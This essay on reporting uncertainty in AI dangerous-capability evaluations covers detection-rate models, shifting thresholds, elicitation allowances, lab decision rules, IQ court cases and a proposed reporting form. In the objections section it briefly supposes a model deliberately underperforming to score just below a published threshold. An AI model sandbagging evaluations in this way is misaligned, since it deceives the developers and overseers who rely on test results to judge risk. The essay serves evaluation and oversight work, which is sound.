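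Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when testing falls behind. They place all dangerous abilities on one scale of severity and assume that a test never detects an ability the model lacks. The tester's estimate is the most severe level that any test detects. A function $r(y)$, the test sensitivity, describes how readily the tests detect an ability at level $y$. If the threshold is at $y^*$ and the model's true level is $y_t$, the chance of missing the crossing is

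$$P(\text{missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral starts at the threshold because passing an easier test can't show that a model has crossed the threshold. In the main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems gain one level per time step. The table compares sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. The chance of a miss is the chance that the tests haven't detected the crossing by level 10, and the delay is averaged over the cases where they do.

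| Tests available | Chance of a miss, sensitivity 2 | Average delay | Chance of a miss, sensitivity 0.5 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level | effectively zero | 0.5 steps | about 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | about 9% | just under 0.5 steps | about 41% | 1.27 steps |

The second row represents a tester who has built good tests up to just past the threshold and little beyond it. If the threshold falls in the poorly tested range, both testers have a more than 80% chance of a miss.

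Bova and colleagues then ask how a tester should spend a fixed budget in each period. They recommend dividing it between tests for abilities near the current frontier and tests for more severe abilities. A tester who builds only the first kind falls further behind as models improve. One who builds tests only for a distant threshold can't see models approaching it, and may even cut spending because models don't seem to be progressing. Dividing the budget protects against uncertainty about the next level of danger. If a tester could forecast that level accurately, it would be best to spend everything on tests at and just below it.

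They also find that a tester who starts late has to invest more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger. For example, if a set of tests takes 24 person-months to build, three people can finish it in eight months. With only two months left, it would take 12 people, assuming they could divide the work perfectly. A tester who starts late also has fewer past results to use in deciding which tests to build.

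The model's numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues don't calculate the best division of the budget, and they found test sensitivities too difficult to estimate from real evaluations. They acknowledge that real tests can produce false alarms and that the greatest dangers may come from combinations of abilities, which don't fit on one scale. The model covers only the lower bound that a successful test provides. Bova and colleagues leave the upper bound, which a developer would need to rule out a capability, for later work.

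The test sensitivity in this model describes whether a tester has tests that can detect an ability, which is different from the standard error of a score. The result therefore supports building difficult tests early, but not running thousands of tasks on every weak model. A developer could write several hundred tasks now, run 31 of them on a model that is far below the threshold, and save the rest for a model that comes closer.

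A test can be hard to check before any model does well on it. If every model scores zero, the tasks may be too hard or broken, and the developer can't tell which from the scores alone. Having human experts try the tasks can settle the question, which is partly why building a good test is slow.

### Thresholds that move or multiply

A result can also become borderline because the developer adds a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has tracked levels for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, which cover significant risks at a lower level of ability than the critical levels. Anthropic added a second weapons threshold in March 2025 and split its AI research threshold in two. It then revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026.

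In the invented test, a model with a true rate of 30% is 20 points below the 50% threshold. With a 5% risk of each mistake and perfect elicitation, the earlier method requires about 62 tasks to determine which side of the threshold the model is on. If the developer adds a tracked level at 35%, the distance to the nearest threshold drops to 5 points and the number of tasks rises to about 950.

A lower threshold doesn't always require that much precision. Google DeepMind applies proportionate safeguards at the tracked levels, so a mistake there should usually have less serious consequences than one at a critical level. A developer that keeps the model and the remaining tasks can also run a longer test when it adds the threshold. Testing every model precisely enough for any threshold someone might set later would be wasteful, but it is reasonable to allow for one the developer is already considering.

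The same score can also be compared with different companies' thresholds. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI defines its High cyber threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its critical cyber level by the extra harm expected from the help a model gives. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google DeepMind's. Expected harm also depends on how the developer releases the model, because anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights. A test result that is far below the threshold when only a few vetted customers get the model could be borderline when the weights are public, so a developer that changes its release plan has to check the margin again.

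### Comparing models and studying safeguards

Developers sometimes need to know how two models differ even when both are far below a threshold. Google DeepMind compares new versions of a model with the last one it fully assessed. It also considers other public models, since a release adds less risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available. Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model over its AI research threshold, lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The last condition depends on how far competitors' models are below the threshold.

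How precise a comparison must be depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. Suppose two models have true rates of 10% and 14% on the invented test. A few dozen tasks can show that both are below 50%. To tell which model has the higher rate, with a 5% risk of each mistake, the developer would need about 1,400 tasks per model, or fewer if both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones.

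Research on safeguards has the same problem. If a safeguard halves a model's success rate from 10% to 5%, the developer needs about 600 tasks with the safeguard and 600 without it to detect the effect. If it halves the rate from 60% to 30%, about 54 of each are enough. Waiting for a stronger model would therefore require fewer tasks, but the developer wouldn't learn whether the safeguard works until it was already needed. The developer could instead test the safeguard on harmless tasks that the weaker model does well, which would also take fewer tasks, though the safeguard might work differently on dangerous ones.

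These reasons don't change how precise a test must be to decide on release, but a test built only for that decision may be useless for other questions. A developer should therefore choose the number of tasks to suit the question that requires the most precision, among those it intends to answer.

### The incentive to claim distance

If a developer is allowed to use a rougher test when its model is far from a threshold, it has a reason to conclude that the model is far away. That conclusion saves the developer the cost of the better test and may let it avoid adding safeguards or delaying a release. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

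Weak elicitation makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer uses its best elicitation methods only when a model scores within 15 points of the 50% threshold. A model with a true rate of 48% scores 33%, 17 points below the threshold, because the prompts were poor. The developer then skips the work that would have revealed the error. This can happen without dishonesty, but a developer that wants a quick release has little reason to look for the mistake.

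Under Google DeepMind's framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level. If the company finds that the model is still distant and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold as part of its response. That makes sense when the alert was set too low, but the company makes this judgement itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

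Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing. A team on a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and spend its remaining effort justifying the dismissal. Competition adds to the pressure. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders can't audit thresholds, a company can adopt weaker ones while claiming to be as safe as its competitors, who then face pressure to do the same.

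The best answer is to have someone else check the claim that a model is far below a threshold. If the claim is true, checking it can take little work. In the invented case, an outside tester with good elicitation could use the 31-task test to confirm that the 10% model is below 50%. A false claim would probably fail the same check. The tester needs full access to the model, though, because a version that refuses dangerous requests could score as low as a model that lacks the capability.

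Current policies don't always require such a check. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic concludes is over its AI research threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. So if Anthropic finds that a model is below the threshold, outsiders may not be required to examine that finding.

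In November 2026, Amodei called for laws that would go further by requiring government agencies or licensed organizations to test frontier models and giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. These evaluators could see how hard a company had tried to elicit an ability, which matters more than the number of tasks when claiming that a model is far below a threshold.

### Precision for a decision and investment in a test

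The margin between a model's capability and the threshold determines only how precise a result must be for today's decision about that model, not how much a developer should invest in the test. Even when 31 tasks are enough to show that a model is below the threshold, the developer may have good reason to write several hundred, have experts check them and keep old models for retesting.

How much effort to put into a better test depends on how soon models could reach the threshold, how long the test takes to build and how many later decisions it will inform. A test that takes 24 person-months to build would not be worth the effort if the developer used it only to clear one very weak model. If the developer uses it for six models over the two years before models reach the threshold, the work averages four person-months per model, and the test is ready when the last of the six comes close.

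## What a point score hides and what a report could say instead

Outsiders can check a claim that a model is far below a threshold only if they know how wrong its score might be. Suppose three developers each report that a model scored 42% on the invented test, 8 points below the 50% at which extra safeguards start. One developer ran about 610 tasks, another about 100 and the third about 24, so the standard errors are roughly 2, 5 and 10 points.

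| Tasks | Standard error | Margin in standard errors | Conformance probability if elicitation was perfect | Conformance probability if better elicitation would add 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 610 | 2 points | 4 | over 99.99% | about 16% |
| about 100 | 5 points | 1.6 | about 95% | about 34% |
| about 24 | 10 points | 0.8 | about 79% | about 42% |

The conformance probability here is the chance that the model's true rate is below 50%. If elicitation was perfect, the model that attempted 610 tasks passes a 95% guard band, the one that attempted 100 narrowly fails because its unrounded probability is 94.5%, and the one that attempted 24 falls well short.

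Allowing 10 points for better elicitation makes all three cases uncertain again, because the best estimate of the true rate could then be as high as 52%, which is above the threshold. If better elicitation would add the full 10 points, the probability that the model is below the threshold is lowest for the longest test, because that test leaves the least doubt that the true rate is about 52%. But 10 points is only the largest gain the tester considers plausible, so each probability could lie anywhere between the values in the last two columns. For the 610-task test, that range is 16% to over 99.99%.

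A reader who sees only "42%" can't tell these cases apart. If the developer also gives the number of tasks, the reader can work out the standard error from Miller's formula, at least for independent tasks. The standard error may account for much of the random error. In the comments on *Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly ask* (2025), a statistics blog post about uncertainty in model evaluation, a researcher recalls a systematic study of machine-learning benchmarks in which sampling noise on the test set was the dominant source of variation. The reader can't calculate the elicitation allowance from the number of tasks, so it has to come from someone who knows what the testers tried.

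### How laboratories and test publishers report results near a limit

Calibration laboratories have rules for this. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, summarizes what the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires. A laboratory that declares whether an item meets a specification must state which decision rule it applied, unless the specification already contains one. It must also report the measurement uncertainty, in the same units as the result or relative to it, in several situations, including when the uncertainty affects whether the item is within the limit.

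That last requirement depends on how close an item is to its limit, since uncertainty rarely matters when the item is far inside it. This works for accredited laboratories because inspectors check their methods. A reader of an AI evaluation usually has no such assurance and needs to know the uncertainty to judge whether the result is far from the threshold, so a developer should always report it.

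Laboratories can also give more than two verdicts. ILAC describes a rule with four, and illustrates it with a guard band as wide as the 95% uncertainty, or about two standard errors. On the invented test with 100 tasks, where the standard error is 5 points, the rule works like this:

| Verdict | Measured value | Score on 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Below the limit by more than the guard band | under 40% |
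| Conditional pass | Below the limit but within the guard band | 40% to 50% |
| Conditional fail | Above the limit but within the guard band | 50% to 60% |
| Fail | Above the limit by more than the guard band | over 60% |

If elicitation was perfect, the 42% score is a pass on 610 tasks, where the guard band is 4 points wide, and a conditional pass on 100 tasks or 24. The verdict separates the strong result from the two weaker ones, but those two get the same verdict even though the chance of being below the threshold is 95% with 100 tasks and 79% with 24. A report therefore still needs to give the error beside the verdict.

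ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the pass/fail rule before anyone takes a measurement, because an item that passes with one guard band can fail with a wider one. AI developers have more freedom to change the rules afterwards. Anthropic, for example, lowered its warning level for virus protocols after a model had come close to it. A report could at least give the date the threshold was set and any earlier value.

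Some regulators fix the guard band themselves. In a formula that ILAC quotes, the World Anti-Doping Agency takes the permitted level of a substance and adds 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty it accepts, so every laboratory uses the same limit. An AI regulator that accepted tests of at least 100 tasks and assumed a 10-point elicitation gain would set the limit for the invented test at about 31.8%. A reader would only have to compare the score with that limit. But a developer with a better test would still be held to the same limit.

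UKAS notes that if the customer hasn't asked for a pass-or-fail verdict, a laboratory may report its measurements beside the specification and let the customer judge, as long as it doesn't imply that the item passed. This would suit outside evaluators of AI models, who could publish the score, its error and the developer's threshold. The developer would then have to explain in public why it considered the margin large enough.

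Educational and psychological testing has a more specific rule. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are a joint product of three American professional organizations and, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*, the gold standard for guidance on testing. They call the score at which a decision changes a cut score, and under the 2014 edition, test publishers should report the standard error near each cut score. (The organizations are revising that edition. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names the committee.)

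The location matters because a test's precision varies with the score. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 3 points for a model at 10% and 5 points for a model at 50%. Before clearing a model that scored 10%, a developer needs to know how often a model at the 50% threshold would score that low by chance, which depends on the standard error at 50%. The difference is greatest when a model solves no tasks, because its calculated standard error is then zero.

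### IQ scores in the US Supreme Court

American courts have had to decide how to treat test error when a person's life depends on the result. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disability. Florida set the limit for disability at an IQ of 70, about two standard deviations below the population average of 100, and a prisoner who had scored above 70 could not present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall, a death row prisoner, had scored 71.

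The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule in *Hall v. Florida* (2014). The majority found that professionals read an IQ score as a range, and that a score of 71 generally means a range from 66 to 76 with 95% confidence. That implies a standard error of about 2.5 points, so Hall's score was 0.4 standard errors above the limit. The 48% model is equally close to its threshold on a 100-task test.

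The Court held that a person whose score falls within the margin of error must be able to present more evidence, for example about how they cope with daily life. It did not rule that everyone in that range has an intellectual disability. This resembles using a pilot test to settle the clear cases and then studying the others more closely. Some states used a cutoff of 75, which is 70 plus a guard band of two standard errors, and Hall did not challenge it.

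The Court also recognized systematic error. If a test is flawed, or examiners keep administering it in the same flawed way, a person can get similar scores each time and all of them can be wrong.

Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on IQ tests. A federal trial court called his a close case, considered other evidence, and found that he was intellectually disabled. The Supreme Court agreed to consider how courts should weigh multiple scores, but it dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith*, on 21 May 2026. According to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*, five justices voted to dismiss and four dissented, and the ruling in Smith's favor stands. The rule from Hall's case also survives, but the Court has given no method for combining scores.

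Smith's lowest score was 72 with a standard error of 3, so its range reached down to 69. The appeals court relied on the bottom of that range in an earlier decision, though it later denied that this alone could settle a case. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected to the earlier decision on the grounds that a true score is more likely to be near the middle of a range than at its end, and that a single low result shouldn't outweigh several higher ones.

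He seems right about random error. Smith's average is 74.6. If each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the average would be about 1.3, and 70 would be more than three standard errors below the average. But averaging doesn't remove a flaw that all the tests share. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, argued that experts have no single accepted method for combining scores and that they interpret the scores alongside other evidence about the person.

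An AI developer with several test results faces the same choice. It can average the results if the tests are repeats of one another. If they measure different skills, as OpenAI's virology and protocol tests do, an average could hide the one skill that matters. Acting whenever any result could be over the threshold is safer but produces more false alarms. For example, the 265-task test clears a 40% model 95% of the time, but five independent tests of that size would all clear it only about 77% of the time.

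Alito also pointed out that the 2014 decision didn't specify a confidence level. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a score of 73 has a 68% range of 70.5 to 75.5, which excludes 70, and a 95% range of 68 to 78, which includes it. Two courts could follow the decision and treat someone with this score differently. An interval in an AI evaluation is similarly hard to use if the developer leaves out its confidence level.

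### A reporting form for AI evaluations

A developer could cover all of this in six entries: the threshold in the test's units, the score with its interval, the allowance for systematic error and the reason for it, the margin divided by the combined error, a graded verdict, and the finding that would change the verdict. The table shows these entries for models that score 10%, 40% and 48% on 100 tasks, with the 15-point allowance from earlier sections.

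| Entry | Score of 10% | Score of 40% | Score of 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50% of tasks | 50% of tasks | 50% of tasks |
| 90% interval for random error | 6% to 16% | 32% to 48% | 40% to 56% |
| Allowance for better elicitation | 15 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| Margin divided by combined error | 40 ÷ 23.2 = 1.7 | 10 ÷ 23.2 = 0.43 | 2 ÷ 23.2 = 0.09 |
| Verdict | Clearly below | Below, not settled | Below, not settled |
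| What would change the verdict | An elicitation gain of more than about 32 points | Evidence that elicitation could add less than 2 points, or a gain of more than 18 | A much longer test with almost no elicitation gap, or a gain of more than 10 points |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, and a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error on each side. The combined error is 1.645 standard errors at the threshold, or 8.2 points, plus the allowance. A ratio above 1 means the result is settled.

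The verdicts correspond to ILAC's four, but the band is wider below the threshold than above it because weak elicitation can only lower a score. A model is clearly below the threshold if it scores under 26.8% and clearly above it if it scores over 58.2%. If there are signs of cheating or leaked answers, the developer needs a second allowance for inflated scores.

The developer also has to justify the 15 points. It might explain that a better scaffold raised the score by 9 points on a sample of tasks whose difficulty is near the threshold, and that it expects fine-tuning to add no more than 6. If it can't put an upper limit on the gain, it should leave the allowance blank, and the verdict can't be "clearly below".

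The last entry is the most useful to a reader who disagrees with the developer. It shows that the verdict on the 10% model would still stand if elicitation added 25 points, but not if it added 66, the gain for GPT-4 Turbo.

### What recent system cards and official guidance provide

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 supplies several of these entries. It gives indicative thresholds in the units of each test, and a reader can calculate the random error from the number of questions. The next table shows the random error at each threshold for the four tests of laboratory skill.

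| Test | Margin | 1.645 standard errors at the threshold | Ratio | Verdict without an elicitation allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 24.5 points above | 4.1 points | 6.0 | Clearly above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 10.5 points below | 7.9 points | 1.3 | Clearly below |
| Tacit knowledge | 4.1 points above | 8.5 points | 0.5 | Above, not settled |
| TroubleshootingBench | 11.6 points above | 6.3 points | 1.8 | Clearly above |

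The ProtocolQA result is the only one that suggests the models lack a skill, and it would become unsettled if better elicitation could add more than 2.6 points. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, which gives the direction of this error but not its size. The TroubleshootingBench verdict is sturdier than it looks. Even if the three questions about each procedure always stood or fell together, the random error would be about 11 points, still slightly less than the margin. (This leaves out the error in the threshold itself.)

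Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 comes closer to a graded verdict, because the trial of weapons planning had a middle zone between acceptable uplift and significant added risk. But Anthropic based that zone on the harm it expected at each level of uplift, not on the trial's error, so the result for Opus 4 counts as acceptable regardless of how many people took part. Anthropic also did not define the ± beside each average. UKAS warns laboratories about a similar problem with the word "accuracy", which one reader might take to mean the size of the error and another the resolution of the display.

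Official guidance is most developed for the score and its interval. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, and acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft has three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

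NIST's companion document on statistical models, AI 800-3, deals with uncertainty in scores. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the document, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rest on unstated assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. The method in AI 800-3 can also divide the variation in scores among its sources, which would help a developer with an unsettled result decide whether to add runs or questions.

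A benchmark doesn't need a decision threshold, so general guidance on benchmarks is less relevant to the margin and the verdict. NAAIMES (2026) explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. It also excludes evaluations of agents that use tools or work on long tasks, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. Many tests of cyber and research ability evaluate such agents.

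### Acting on the upper bound

The six entries describe a result but don't commit the developer to do anything. Under one proposal, the developer would also commit to forecasting a range for what the model could do with better elicitation, and to treating the model differently if the 95% upper bound of that range crosses the capability threshold. This relies on a probability because no test could show that nobody will ever elicit more capability from the model.

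When random error is the only uncertainty, this rule is the same as a 95% guard band. The difference is in how it handles elicitation. Suppose a model scores 42% with a standard error of 5 points, and the developer expects better elicitation to add about 5 points, with a standard deviation of 4. If the two errors are normal and independent, the upper bound is

$$42 + 5 + 1.645\sqrt{5^2 + 4^2} \approx 57.5$$

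This is above the 50% threshold, so the developer has to act. The model would have to score about 34.5% or less to stay under the threshold. A fixed allowance of 10 points would lower that limit to 31.8%, because it assumes the worst luck and the worst elicitation at the same time.

The more generous limit is justified only if the developer can forecast elicitation gains well. It could test this by spending a set amount on elicitation, predicting what ten times as much would achieve, and later checking the prediction. If its 95% upper bounds are sound, about one result in 20 should exceed them. Three or more results in ten independent forecasts would exceed them only about 1% of the time, so a developer that sees this many should widen its ranges. Forecasts that all fail because of the same breakthrough are not independent, and a good record in years without a breakthrough does not rule out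 a later one. Until the developer has a good forecasting record, the fixed allowance is safer.

The Supreme Court applied a mirror image of this rule in *Moore v. Texas* (2017), which both sides discuss in *Hamm v. Smith*. A prisoner's score of 74 had a range of 69 to 79. Because the lower end was at or below 70, the Texas court had to go on to consider how he functioned in daily life. Texas had given reasons, such as possible depression on the day of the test, to think his true score was in the upper part of the range. The Supreme Court held that other sources of imprecision can't make the test's own range narrower. A developer should be equally cautious about explaining away the top of a model's range.

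### Objections to fuller reporting

One objection is that all these figures look more exact than they are. The elicitation allowance is partly a guess, so a ratio of 0.43 that depends on it can be mistaken for a measurement. Readers may also misunderstand intervals. *The Comedy of Measurement Errors*, a paper on psychological testing, argues that test scores should come with an interval but finds that misinterpretations are widespread, even in authoritative sources. The greatest danger is a narrow interval that covers only random error. A reader who sees "42%, plus or minus 3 points" might rule out a score above 50%, even though better prompts might add 10 points.

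This is a good reason to round the figures and print the allowance next to the interval. Going back to a point score would not help, because it looks just as exact and gives the reader no way to find the error. If the allowance is little more than a guess, the developer can show how much depends on it by giving two probabilities. For the 100-task test with a score of 42%, these would be about 95% with perfect elicitation and about 34% with the full 10-point gain.

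Publishing exact thresholds could also be dangerous. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards could tune its tests so that its model scores just below the threshold. A model that underperforms on purpose could target a score just below it if the threshold appeared in its training data. Publishing details of the steps at which a model fails could show attackers where they need other help.

The last of these risks is probably the most serious, but it comes from publishing the tasks and failures rather than the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish many of their numerical thresholds, including some for biological weapons. If a number is sensitive, the developer could publish only the ratio and the verdict and give the complete form to a regulator or an outside evaluator. A ratio of 0.43 shows that a result is unsettled without revealing the score or the threshold. ISED's *What information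 should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, notes that disclosure norms vary among developers, outside evaluators, agencies and researchers, and proposes principles for all of them.

The form is harder to use when a threshold is too vague to express in units. Neither "meaningful help to a novice" nor the ability to replace a junior researcher has a natural score. A developer can still fill in the form for each indicative threshold and explain separately how well the test represents the capability. Courts treat IQ scores similarly. They accept that "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number", in the words of the 2014 decision, but still use the scores to help decide which cases need closer study.

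When the evidence is people's judgement, a report can show how reliable those people are. In an example from UKAS, the rule for classifying smells requires the examiner to score at least 99.5% in a daily proficiency test. Anthropic's survey of whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher could have asked each person for a probability and compared their earlier estimates with what models later did. If a developer can't express a threshold in any units, it should leave that entry blank. It then has no margin to report, and its claim that a model is "far below" the threshold is only an opinion.

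Finally, many readers want one number. An executive deciding on a release, or a journalist writing a single paragraph, may not read six entries about every test. *Evaluation Cards*, a proposal for presenting AI test results, offers research and non-research readers different views of the same information. Its monitoring tool covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models and has revealed systematic gaps in what developers report.

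If a report has room for only one number, the ratio of margin to combined error is better than the score, because it means the same thing on every test and already includes the error. But the ratio doesn't show where the error comes from. For a model that scores 42%, a ratio of about 0.44 could come from a 21-task test with perfect elicitation or a 600-task test with a 15-point allowance for elicitation. A longer test would fix the problem in the 21-task case but barely help in the 600-task case, so whoever decides what to do next still needs the full form.
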